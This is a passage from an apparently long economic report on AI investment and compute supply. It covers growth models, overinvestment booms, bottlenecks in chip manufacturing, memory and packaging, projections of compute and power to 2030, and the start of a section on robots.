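The planner's spending is the least believable result. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around a quarter of world output, because full automation could take over much of the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. Accounting for obstacles to capturing the benefits of research barely changes this figure. Adding investors' doubts reduces it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still take the gap between modeled and actual spending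 as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

GATE leaves out robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets software alone replace people at every task, although many tasks need physical equipment. The model also has no separate limits on electricity supply or chip manufacturing, which enter only through the adjustment cost. These omissions make growth too easy. Critics who think GATE makes growth too hard object that it leaves out technical progress outside AI and allows a software-only intelligence explosion only if the whole economy also grows at an absurd rate. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The formulas are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter. One important assumption is how steeply the adjustment cost rises, and there is little evidence for it.

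### Booms that overshoot

By default, the planner in GATE knows how far automation will go, but real investors have to find out by building. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026) models this search. Li is a Federal Reserve economist, and the July note gives his own views.

A new technology could eventually multiply productivity by A, but nobody knows how large A is. The gain arrives only as firms install new capital. Unlike in Solow's model, the new capital also makes older equipment more productive. If K₀ is the original capital stock and α is the exponent on capital in production, the economy needs a stock of

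K* = A^(1/(1−α)) × K₀

to get the full benefit. Until then, output rises in proportion to capital and returns don't diminish, so investors can't tell how close they are to K*. They discover it only when returns drop.

Suppose α is one third and the technology raises productivity by 50%. Firms then need 1.84 times the original capital. If growing optimism leads them to build three times the original amount, they have 63% more than they need, and the return on an extra machine is 28% lower than at K*.

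Investors in the model are rational and account for the risk of overshooting. Investment speeds up if they become optimistic fast enough as the technology keeps improving. A sufficient condition is that each time the gains double, the chance of progress stopping, per small unit of further progress, falls by more than half. In one of Li's earlier simulations, the boom lasts nine years before it overshoots.

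Li compares this with the 1990s, when American investment in equipment and intellectual property grew towards a peak of 11.5% of GDP in 2000. That investment left behind unused fibre-optic cable. By the first quarter of 2026, the share was just below its 2000 peak and about 0.8 percentage points above its 2024 level. The rise is consistent with Li's model but can't show how large the gains from AI will be.

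Li assumes that capital never wears out, which makes an excess permanent. At GATE's wear rate of 30% a year, a 63% excess of chips would disappear in under a year and a half if owners stopped buying. The same excess of buildings, which lose 2.8% a year, would take about 17 years to disappear. An AI bust could therefore leave a surplus of data-centre buildings and power connections long after any surplus of chips had gone.

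Overbuilding may also have lasting benefits. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), optimistic valuations can lead to more productive capacity that remains even after the valuations fall, partly because AI capital shifts income to owners who save a large share of it. For chips, that extra capacity lasts only if the owners keep paying for replacements.

### When AI capital is scarce

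Luduvice and Pinheiro use their price index to estimate the AI capital stock in 2019 dollars. It rises from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, or about 85% a year, but remains below 5% of the value of structures. They measure investment by the money flowing into AI companies, including through mergers and share offerings. A merger can change who owns a chip without adding one, so the total is a rough guide to hardware. The borrowed depreciation rate matters less, because investment is growing so fast that a rate of 35% instead of 15.6% would make the stock only about a sixth smaller.

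They also estimate how easily AI capital can replace skilled workers and their equipment. The elasticity of substitution is 0.89, so the two are weak complements. Because their AI series is short, they use official data on computers and related equipment instead, so the estimate reflects computing in general more than recent AI systems.

In one simulation, the weight of AI in production doubles, from about 2.4% to 4.8% of the part that combines AI with skilled labour and equipment. Output ends up 1.9% lower, even after firms build 81% more AI capital, because the economy now relies more on an input it has little of. In another simulation, the price of AI capital halves and output rises by 1%. Hardly any of that gain comes in the first period, because new capital starts work only in the next. With both changes together, output stays almost the same.

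The fall in output resembles the case in the task model where automation without enough machines made the economy poorer. It applies when an economy has to use more AI, for example because managers order it before the hardware is ready. Firms free to choose could keep their old methods until AI capital became cheap enough.

Shortages of other inputs can also limit how much cheap AI capital raises output. Bontadini and colleagues stress organisational capital, such as redesigned procedures and staff who know how to use the new systems, and find a pattern consistent with too little investment in it. Their evidence is incomplete because many firms rent AI through cloud services and national accounts often record the rent as an everyday expense, so the data miss some of the AI capital those firms use. If Bontadini and colleagues are right, AI could keep getting cheaper for years while output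 responds slowly, even with plenty of chips available.

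## Which steps in making AI chips are short of capacity?

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and Broadcom works with Google on Google's TPUs, but both pay other companies to manufacture the chips. An accelerator passes through half a dozen industries before it reaches a data centre, and some of the steps have only one to three suppliers worldwide.

### From wafer to data centre

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, on which a factory builds transistors and wiring layer by layer. For the leading AI accelerators, that factory almost always belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is the largest of the foundries, companies that make chips designed by other firms.

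Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries, but a customer can't send them a design made for TSMC, because each foundry's process has its own rules. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that a customer needs two or three years to make full use of a new process and another year or two to reach full production. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he put the total at about five years. Wei has a commercial reason to stress how hard TSMC is to replace, but his claim is consistent with the fact that the leading AI chips still come from TSMC, even though Samsung has plenty of money and Intel has the support of the US government.

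Foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A rival would have to reproduce a light source that vaporises droplets of tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second, and mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. ASML took about two decades to get the technology ready for mass production. A shortage of EUV machines slows the growth of wafer capacity but doesn't reduce current output.

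The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies (single pieces of silicon) with thousands of vertical connections running through them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. A newcomer would have to learn to thin and stack the dies with very few defects, since one bad die can ruin the stack. Each customer would then test the memory with its own processor before buying.

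Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory in one unit. In TSMC's main method for AI chips, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies sit side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, and specialist packaging firms such as ASE do related work. Switching away from TSMC is hard because of the size of the packages, since a firm that makes good small ones can't necessarily make large ones. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC is mass-producing packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Wei told investors in October that he thought no other company could do this.

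After packaging, manufacturers test the chips, mostly on machines from Advantest and Teradyne, and mount them on circuit boards with other chips that regulate the power supply. Data centres connect thousands of accelerators using optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Each transceiver needs a small circuit board and lasers, which come from firms such as Lumentum and Coherent. These parts have more suppliers than HBM or EUV machines, but a buyer still has to test a new supplier's parts before relying on them.

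Companies such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Asustek then build the boards into servers. Wei named all three when he praised Taiwan's AI suppliers in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A customer can move an order to another server maker much faster than it can move a chip design to another foundry.

### Where the shortages were in 2026

At the start of the year, wafers seemed to be the main problem. Cloud companies told Wei that silicon from TSMC was their bottleneck and that they had begun arranging electricity five or six years earlier. In March, Lee reported for Reuters that Broadcom faced the same limit. Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing there, said that until a few years ago he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite", but that it had now "choked the supply chain in 2026".

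Wafers were still short in October, when Wei said the gap between supply and demand remained large (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He said customers kept asking for more even as TSMC expanded, and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

In July, Wei told TSMC's investors that packaging capacity was also so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing method because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and it can sell more of them if Intel packages more chips. Packaging brought in only slightly more than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes the shortage pushing work towards other foundries, assemblers and testing firms. Wei said in October that TSMC's own packaging method, CoWoS, was still customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球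 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

Some of the scarce parts are made with old technology. Wei said in July that power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. Foundries make these chips with processes that were state of the art around twenty years ago or more. He also said that testing machines were in short supply because some new products need far more testing than TSMC had expected.

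Memory has some of the longest waits. Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*, from June, reports that SK Hynix was predicting lead times stretching as far as 2028, and that Samsung and Micron also had record backlogs. These figures cover all memory, not only the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips. HBM competes with other memory for factory space, so making it for AI leaves less capacity for the memory in phones and laptops. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, had warned in January that higher memory prices would leave almost no growth in the number of phones and PCs sold. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that in October he was planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components were hurting consumer markets.

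Nvidia gets most of these parts from the same suppliers as everyone else. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early June that the supply of its AI chips was still heavily constrained, despite the full support of its manufacturing partners.

Ramachandran also reported a shortage of lasers, even though several companies make them. The wait for circuit boards for optical transceivers had grown from about six weeks to six months, because suppliers in Taiwan and China had reached their limits. He wasn't very worried, since he expected new suppliers and expansion to relieve these shortages. But EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), from 4 December, still listed optical parts and circuit boards among Broadcom's constraints. EconoTimes also expects wafers and packaging to stay in short supply through 2027 and 2028, though it names no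 source. Wei had said in January that TSMC's new spending would add little capacity before 2028.

TSMC has given conflicting accounts of whether chipmaking equipment is in short supply. In June, Wei said the company couldn't get enough of it because the toolmakers were short of components themselves. Six weeks later, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with toolmakers well in advance. Both statements could be true if the plans already allow for slow deliveries. Some materials were also at risk. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had affected supplies of chemicals for advanced chips, and TSMC had been watching its helium supply since March.

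### Does TSMC meet only a third of demand?

In early 2026, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had recently told investors that the company's most advanced production lines could meet only a third of customers' demand. Wei gave no such figure on the January or July earnings calls. In January he said only that capacity was "very tight".

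In July a Deutsche Bank analyst told Wei that investors assumed demand for TSMC's most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big. The analyst's range would mean TSMC could meet 67% to 77% of demand. If it could meet only a third, demand would be 200% above supply. Wei may have used the one-third figure on another occasion, but nothing in the two calls supports it.

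Even if Wei was quoted accurately, it is unclear what he counted as demand. On the July call, he said he believed each customer was telling the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC makes its own judgement before building.

### Why the scarcest step keeps moving

Within a given design, the elasticity of substitution between an accelerator's parts is close to zero, since extra processor dies can't make up for missing memory. If we measure each part by the number of accelerators it is enough for, then

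finished accelerators = the smallest of (dies, memory, packaging, boards)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Dies | Memory | Packaging | Boards | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 108 | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| 30% more packaging | 120 | 108 | 130 | 115 | 108 |
| 30% more memory as well | 120 | 140 | 130 | 115 | 115 |

Expanding packaging by 30% raises output by only 8%, because memory then runs short. Expanding memory by 30% as well adds less than 7% more, because boards run short next. Since only the scarcest part limits output at any one time, looking at packaging alone would greatly overstate the benefit of a new packaging plant, and adding the four separate shortages together would overstate the problem.

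The suppliers also expand at different speeds. According to Wei, a new wafer factory takes two to three years to build. Makers of simpler parts can usually expand faster, but they may not start until their customers' orders have risen sharply.

The capacity needed at each step also changes as the products change. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the accelerators. These CPUs use the same advanced wafers, so TSMC has to work out with its customers how to divide the wafers between the two. A new accelerator may also need a larger package or longer testing than the last one, and a packaging line that was adequate for the old product can then be too small for the new one.

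TSMC deals with this by keeping part of its budget flexible. It planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, with 10% to 20% going to packaging, testing, masks and some other items. Wei said the bottleneck was sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging and testing, so TSMC moved money to whichever needed it. It can also get more from existing factories, for instance by converting 5-nanometre equipment to its newer 3-nanometre process.

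Wei's shift from wafers in January to packaging in July is weak evidence that the main shortage changed, because he was answering different questions and in July still described the wafer gap as very big. An accelerator may have only one scarcest part, but Nvidia and Broadcom sell many products, and different parts can limit different products at the same time.

### Prices, queues and long contracts

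When a product is scarce, its maker can raise the price until some buyers give up, or hold the price down and decide how much each buyer gets. Memory makers have relied more on raising prices. On the July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 86%. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Samsung forecast third-quarter operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier.

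TSMC has been more restrained in raising prices. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, but Huang has credited fuller factories and lower costs for much of the improvement. In January he said that price increases over the previous few years had only just covered inflation in TSMC's costs. An analyst had estimated that TSMC's average wafer price rose about 20% in each of the last two years, but this was partly because customers moved to newer, more expensive processes. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers couldn't survive it.

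A product that costs $14 to make would sell for $100 at a gross margin of 86%, but for about $42 at TSMC's margin.

Because TSMC keeps its prices below what some buyers would pay, it has to ration its supply. Maruccia, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. The gap between orders and supply therefore partly reflects TSMC's prices. If TSMC raised them, some customers would order less and the gap would shrink, even though TSMC made no more wafers. So a bigger gap for wafers than for memory wouldn't necessarily mean wafers were scarcer.

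Buyers have also started to reserve supply years ahead. Ramachandran said in March that many customers were signing agreements that secured capacity for as long as three to four years. Samsung said the same month that it was working with major customers to move to contracts of three to five years. These contracts give buyers a more certain supply and protect manufacturers if demand falls, but they leave other companies to compete for the remaining output.

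### Are customers ordering more than they need?

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose three companies each need 100 chips, but the manufacturer can make only 200 and divides them in proportion to orders.

| Orders from A, B and C | Total orders | A receives | B and C each receive | Supply as a share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 67 | 67 | 67% |
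| 200, 100, 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 200, 200, 200 | 600 | 67 | 67 | 33% |

Suppose customers need 300 chips and the manufacturer can make only 200. If one customer doubles its order, it can get everything it needs, but the others get less. If they all double their orders, nobody gains, and the manufacturer seems to meet only a third of demand when it really meets two thirds. If it then builds enough capacity for the 600 chips ordered, half of that capacity will stand idle.

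The shortage in this example is real in every row, but over-ordering makes it look larger. To measure its actual size, we would need to know whether buyers install or store the chips they receive, whether they pay for what they order, and whether they cancel orders once deliveries speed up.

Wei says TSMC follows the progress of its customers' customers' data centres, including the buildings and server racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. This is some evidence against hoarding, but it comes from the seller, and TSMC hasn't published the results. Epoch AI's chip counts can't show whether chips are being hoarded, because they include chips not yet installed.

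The memory makers' profits are better evidence than orders that buyers are willing to pay, because they come from actual sales at high prices, while a company that can cancel may order too many chips at little cost. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether demand was real, and he spent three or four months questioning cloud companies about it. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he also checked that they could afford the chips. The long contracts are also evidence of real demand if they are binding, because a customer that has to pay for four years of supply is unlikely to order double what it needs.

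The number of parts in short supply is weaker evidence of limited capacity than it may seem, because exaggerated orders in one market can spread to others. A server maker that orders too many processors will probably order too many boards and lasers to go with them. The board shortage is the easiest to doubt, because boards have several suppliers and a worried buyer can place the same order with two of them and cancel one later. Such duplicates could explain some of the increase from six weeks to six months. Duplicate orders are much harder to place for leading-edge wafers, because a customer would need years to prepare its chip for a second foundry.

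The 2026 evidence makes it very likely that wafers, packaging and memory were in short supply. It doesn't show how much more capacity customers would have used at the prices they were paying. Figures on cancelled orders and rental prices for existing AI chips would help, because they don't depend on what manufacturers or buyers choose to report about demand.

Buyers who place honest orders can also be wrong about the future, as in Li's model of booms that overshoot. Like Li, Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, looks back to the 1990s. Investment by listed American telecommunications service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, even though use of digital communication kept growing. Marciniak notes that much of today's spending comes from profitable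 companies with large cash flows, while many of the telecommunications firms had borrowed heavily. That makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely, but today's companies could still cut their orders. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in October that chipmakers would notice quickly if AI developers slowed their work or money became more expensive.

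## How fast can chip supply grow?

The stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but how long that can last depends on deliveries of new chips, which are growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. In a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry, it put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

Epoch AI sees some signs that deliveries are slowing, but they aren't statistically significant, and Nvidia was between two generations of chips. By the end of July it had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin processors. Deliveries of Google's TPUs were growing much faster. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much compute as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips and switched to more powerful ones.

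### Four sources of growth

Foundries can make more wafers, AI can take a larger share of them, designers can get more compute out of each wafer, and owners can keep their chips in use for longer. Leaving aside how long chips last,

new compute per year = leading-edge wafers × AI's share × compute per wafer

Suppose AI's share of leading-edge wafers rises from 20% to 80% over three years. This shift alone would quadruple annual production of AI compute, but it can happen only once. Suppose also that foundries make 25% more wafers each year and each wafer yields 40% more compute. Production would then grow about 2.8-fold a year during the shift and 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4) afterwards. Growth slows even though factories are expanding as fast as before, so a few years of rapid growth in AI chips are weak evidence of how fast factories can expand.

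The actual share is lower than 20%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000 of the 3.2–3.5 million that foundries made. Raising the share from 12% to 80% would multiply AI chip output by 6.7. If the other two rates match the illustration, deliveries of new compute could keep growing 2.5-fold a year for about five years before AI's share reached 80%.

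AI companies can get those wafers by outbidding the makers of phones, PCs and networking chips. This is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls advanced logic a "softer constraint" than memory or packaging in 2024 and 2025. Epoch expects wafers to become a more serious problem as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to 3-nanometre production. The 12% leaves out smaller designers and the ordinary processors that AI servers need, so AI's actual share is already somewhat higher.

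In packaging and memory, the same four companies already used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, so further growth has to come mainly from new capacity or better use of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* (2026), TSMC could package about 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month in late 2024 and 80,000 at the end of 2025, and was aiming for 130,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily between those dates, average capacity will be about 83% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Delivering 2.5 times as much compute would then require about 37% more compute per packaging wafer.

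American chip designers have also had a one-off gain in HBM supply. US export controls cut off China, a major buyer, around the end of 2024, and American designers soon took up the memory it had been buying. But newer chips each need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, so a memory maker that doubles its output may supply no more accelerators than before. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

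Memory makers can still convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but they lose much more ordinary memory than they gain in HBM. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in March that HBM takes four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). He expected the memory shortage to halve smartphone shipments. That is far more pessimistic than TSMC's January forecast of almost no growth in phones and PCs.

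### More lithography machines

Once AI has most of the leading-edge wafers, its growth depends much more on how fast foundries can make more, which requires EUV machines. ASML shipped 44 of its standard ("low-NA") EUV machines in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said it would add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) works this out as about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

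These add to a large existing fleet. This estimate assumes that chipmakers had 300 machines in service at the end of 2025, a round number, and that all were as fast as the current model, which processes 230 wafers an hour. A new model due in early 2027 processes 260. If ASML delivers only the new model from then on, the fleet's capacity grows by 22% in 2026, 26% in 2027 and 27% in 2028, close to the 25% in the illustration. Actual growth could be faster, because many machines in service are older and slower, and ASML also sells upgrades that speed up existing machines. But chip output could grow more slowly, because newer processes may need more exposures per wafer and memory makers also buy EUV machines.

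Patel argued in March that ASML's output, then fewer than 100 machines a year, could be the ultimate limit on AI compute after 2028. ASML's later plans would raise output above 100, but his argument doesn't depend on output staying below that number. Growth of 27% a year is fast for such complicated machines, but far slower than the recent growth of AI compute.

ASML may be able to expand further. In July, its management told investors that it could meet demand without new clean rooms, so expansion would not have to wait for that long construction project, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). But by October, it expected even the planned increases to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It was looking for ways to make more machines in 2028 but had not announced a new target. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

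### How long new plants take

张 reports that in October 2026 TSMC had almost 25 projects under way, and planned 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

| TSMC plant | Position in October 2026 | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Extra 3-nanometre plant, Tainan, Taiwan | Just announced | First half of 2028 |
| Second plant, Arizona, United States | Building finished, equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
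| Third plant, Arizona, United States | Ahead of the earlier schedule | 2028 at the earliest |
| Second plant, Japan | On schedule | 2028 |

The Tainan plant would start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement, faster than TSMC's usual two to three years. That may be because TSMC had prepared the site beforehand, so the table isn't enough to tell whether Taiwan builds faster than the United States or Japan. At the Arizona plant, even with the building finished, TSMC needs another 9 to 12 months to install equipment and start production. Epoch AI estimates that it then takes about 16 weeks to build a processor die into a finished accelerator and ship it.

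Most growth before 2028 therefore has to come from existing lines and plants already under construction. 张 reports that TSMC expects capacity for its newest process, 2-nanometre, to more than double in 2027. Much of that capacity will go to phones as well as AI.

The memory makers are in a similar position. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected their shortage of HBM to last through 2027. They are investing heavily, and ASML expects its equipment sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026. For the years after 2027, there is more evidence about demand than about supply. In the transcript *ASML Holding NV*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said chipmakers expected to fall short of demand until at least 2028 and were announcing new plants as a result. TSMC has promised to spend more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, but neither it nor the memory makers have published capacity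 figures that show how much they can make in 2030.

### Faster chips and longer lives

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per wafer probably grew more slowly, because joining two large dies in one package makes the "chip" about twice as fast but uses twice as much silicon. The 40% in the illustration allows for some of this, though nobody has measured it directly.

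Peak speed also misses some improvements. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. For running agents, then, supply has recently grown much faster than the number of H100 equivalents.

Keeping chips in use longer adds to the stock without new wafers, but the gain is small when deliveries are growing quickly, because old chips are then a small share of the total. The table compares the stock when every chip lasts six years with the stock when every chip lasts three.

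| Yearly growth in deliveries | Extra compute from the longer life |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1.75-fold | 19% |
| 2.5-fold | 6% |

Longer chip lives thus matter most if chip supply stalls, which is also when owners have the strongest reason to keep old chips. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* quotes Patel as claiming that an H100 is worth more today than it was three years ago. This seems to conflict with the rapid fall in quality-adjusted prices for new accelerators that Luduvice and Pinheiro measured, but their data end in 2024, and in a severe shortage a buyer may pay a premium for any chip available now. By contrast, an owner who can't get more electricity may do better to replace old chips early, because new ones do more work per watt.

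### Why suppliers hold back

Most of the cost of a chip plant comes before it makes anything. If demand then falls, the owner still has to pay for the building and equipment, and the equipment may be out of date by the time demand returns.

Suppose a plant costs $30 billion and can earn $12 billion a year after running costs, for five years, until its technology is obsolete. There is a 70% chance that demand holds up. If it doesn't, the plant earns nothing. Building now has an expected profit of

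0.7 × $60 billion − $30 billion = $12 billion

If the owner waits a year to see what happens, it loses a year of earnings but avoids building a useless plant. The expected profit is then

0.7 × ($48 billion − $30 billion) = $12.6 billion

So the manufacturer waits, although building now would be profitable on average. The lost year may cost an AI company that can't get chips far more than $12 billion, but the manufacturer doesn't bear that cost.

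Customers can change the decision by taking on some of the risk. A promise to pay $10 billion if demand collapses raises the expected profit from building now to $15 billion, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. In *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC*, Jacobs (2026) notes that multi-year contracts support heavy investment by giving suppliers a clearer view of demand. Some buyers have reportedly gone further and offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

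Public forecasts from suppliers have been cautious. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect its 2026 sales to be below those of 2025. A year later, it expected 2026 sales to be about 36% higher than in 2025. Listed companies have legal and financial reasons to avoid promising too much, so the earlier statement may not have been ASML's best guess. Even so, a supplier's public forecast may be a poor guide to what it can deliver a year later.

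TSMC is less hesitant to invest than it was, but its investment is growing much more slowly than AI compute. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its 2026 budget at $60–64 billion in October despite stronger sales. For 2027, analysts' forecasts average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts are roughly 20% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 range. For AI compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, most of the growth would have to come from better chips and from wafers diverted from other customers.

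### Is electricity the tighter limit?

AI companies also need enough electricity to run the chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle* argues that the main constraint is moving from chips to energy, citing backlogs of two to three years for gas turbines and grid connections, and multi-year delays for transformers.

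Most of the other evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are the tighter limit for now. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy what actually bottlenecks the AI buildout in 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered chips the constraint in February but thought energy would probably take over by 2027. Cloud companies had also told TSMC in January that chips were the constraint. Patel agreed in March, arguing that data centres can get around the grid with their own generators, such as converted aircraft engines and fuel cells. TSMC and SemiAnalysis both benefit when chips seem important, but OpenAI buys both chips and power, so it has less reason to favour chips.

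Prices help explain why builders can work around a shortage of power. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000 and its power draw at 700 watts. Running one all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $600. If electricity from on-site generators costs twice as much, the owner pays another $600 a year, which is little compared with the value of putting a $25,000 chip to work months earlier. Cooling and other equipment add to the bill but don't change the conclusion. A buyer who can't get enough HBM has no comparable alternative.

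Data centres have also kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025. Memory prices rose sharply, which suggests that electricity was not the tighter limit for the industry as a whole. If it had been, unused chips should have piled up and chipmakers should have had trouble raising prices. Some companies may still be stockpiling chips, and a particular site can wait years for a power connection even while the industry is short of chips.

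### Projections to 2030

Electricity could still become the tighter limit if compute keeps growing at its recent pace. The next table illustrates this but is not a forecast. It starts from a stock of 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with 10 million added that year, and ignores retirements. As before, wafer supply grows by 25% a year and compute per wafer by 40%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that total performance grew about 2.6-fold a year, power 2-fold and hardware cost 1.9-fold, and the table assumes that power and cost per unit of compute keep falling at the rates these figures imply. Spending starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025, which includes some equipment unrelated to AI and leaves out other buyers.

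| Growth in yearly deliveries, 2026–2030 | Stock in 2030 (million H100 equivalents) | AI's share of leading-edge wafers | Power needed | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold throughout | 1,600 | 71% | 320 GW | $8.4 trillion |
| 2.5-fold to 2027, then 1.75-fold | 740 | 24% | 140 GW | $2.9 trillion |
| 1.75-fold throughout | 375 | 12% | 70 GW | $1.4 trillion |

On the fastest path, there are just about enough wafers if AI can take most of them, but power and money are harder to find. Creative Strategies cites estimates that all US data centres will use about 604 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is 13.2% of the country's electricity and an average of 69 gigawatts. The fastest path needs more than four times that much power worldwide. It also needs spending equal to around 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that capital spending by the largest cloud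 companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, growing about 1.5-fold a year. The fastest path needs spending to grow almost 1.9-fold a year. Spending may grow that fast in 2026, but keeping up that rate until 2030 would require enormous AI revenues or investors willing to wait for them. Cunningham and colleagues also name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute.

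Published projections mostly stop earlier or cover only part of the supply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 for a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, or about tenfold by December 2027. It gives the leading company about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the start of the forecast period, or 5–10% of the world total, which implies a world stock of 5–10 million then and 50–100 million by the end of 2027. Even so, measured growth has been faster so far, at 2.6-fold a year. If that rate continues, the stock will reach about 100 million by the end of 2027, the top of the implied range.

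In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. That is about 4,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025, so the largest run would have to grow about fourfold a year for six years to reach it by the end of 2030. The world's chip stock tripled in 2025, and deliveries have since grown more slowly than that. To sustain fourfold growth, AI developers would have to give their largest runs a growing share of the world's chips, train for longer, or get more useful work out of each chip.

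## How far does the supply of robots limit AI in the physical economy?

With enough chips, an AI system could plan every delivery in a city, but a person or a machine would still have to carry the parcels. How much a shortage of robots holds back the economy depends on how much physical work is needed for growth and whether people have to do it.

### Work that growth can't do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sorts work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, much of which is physical. Arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

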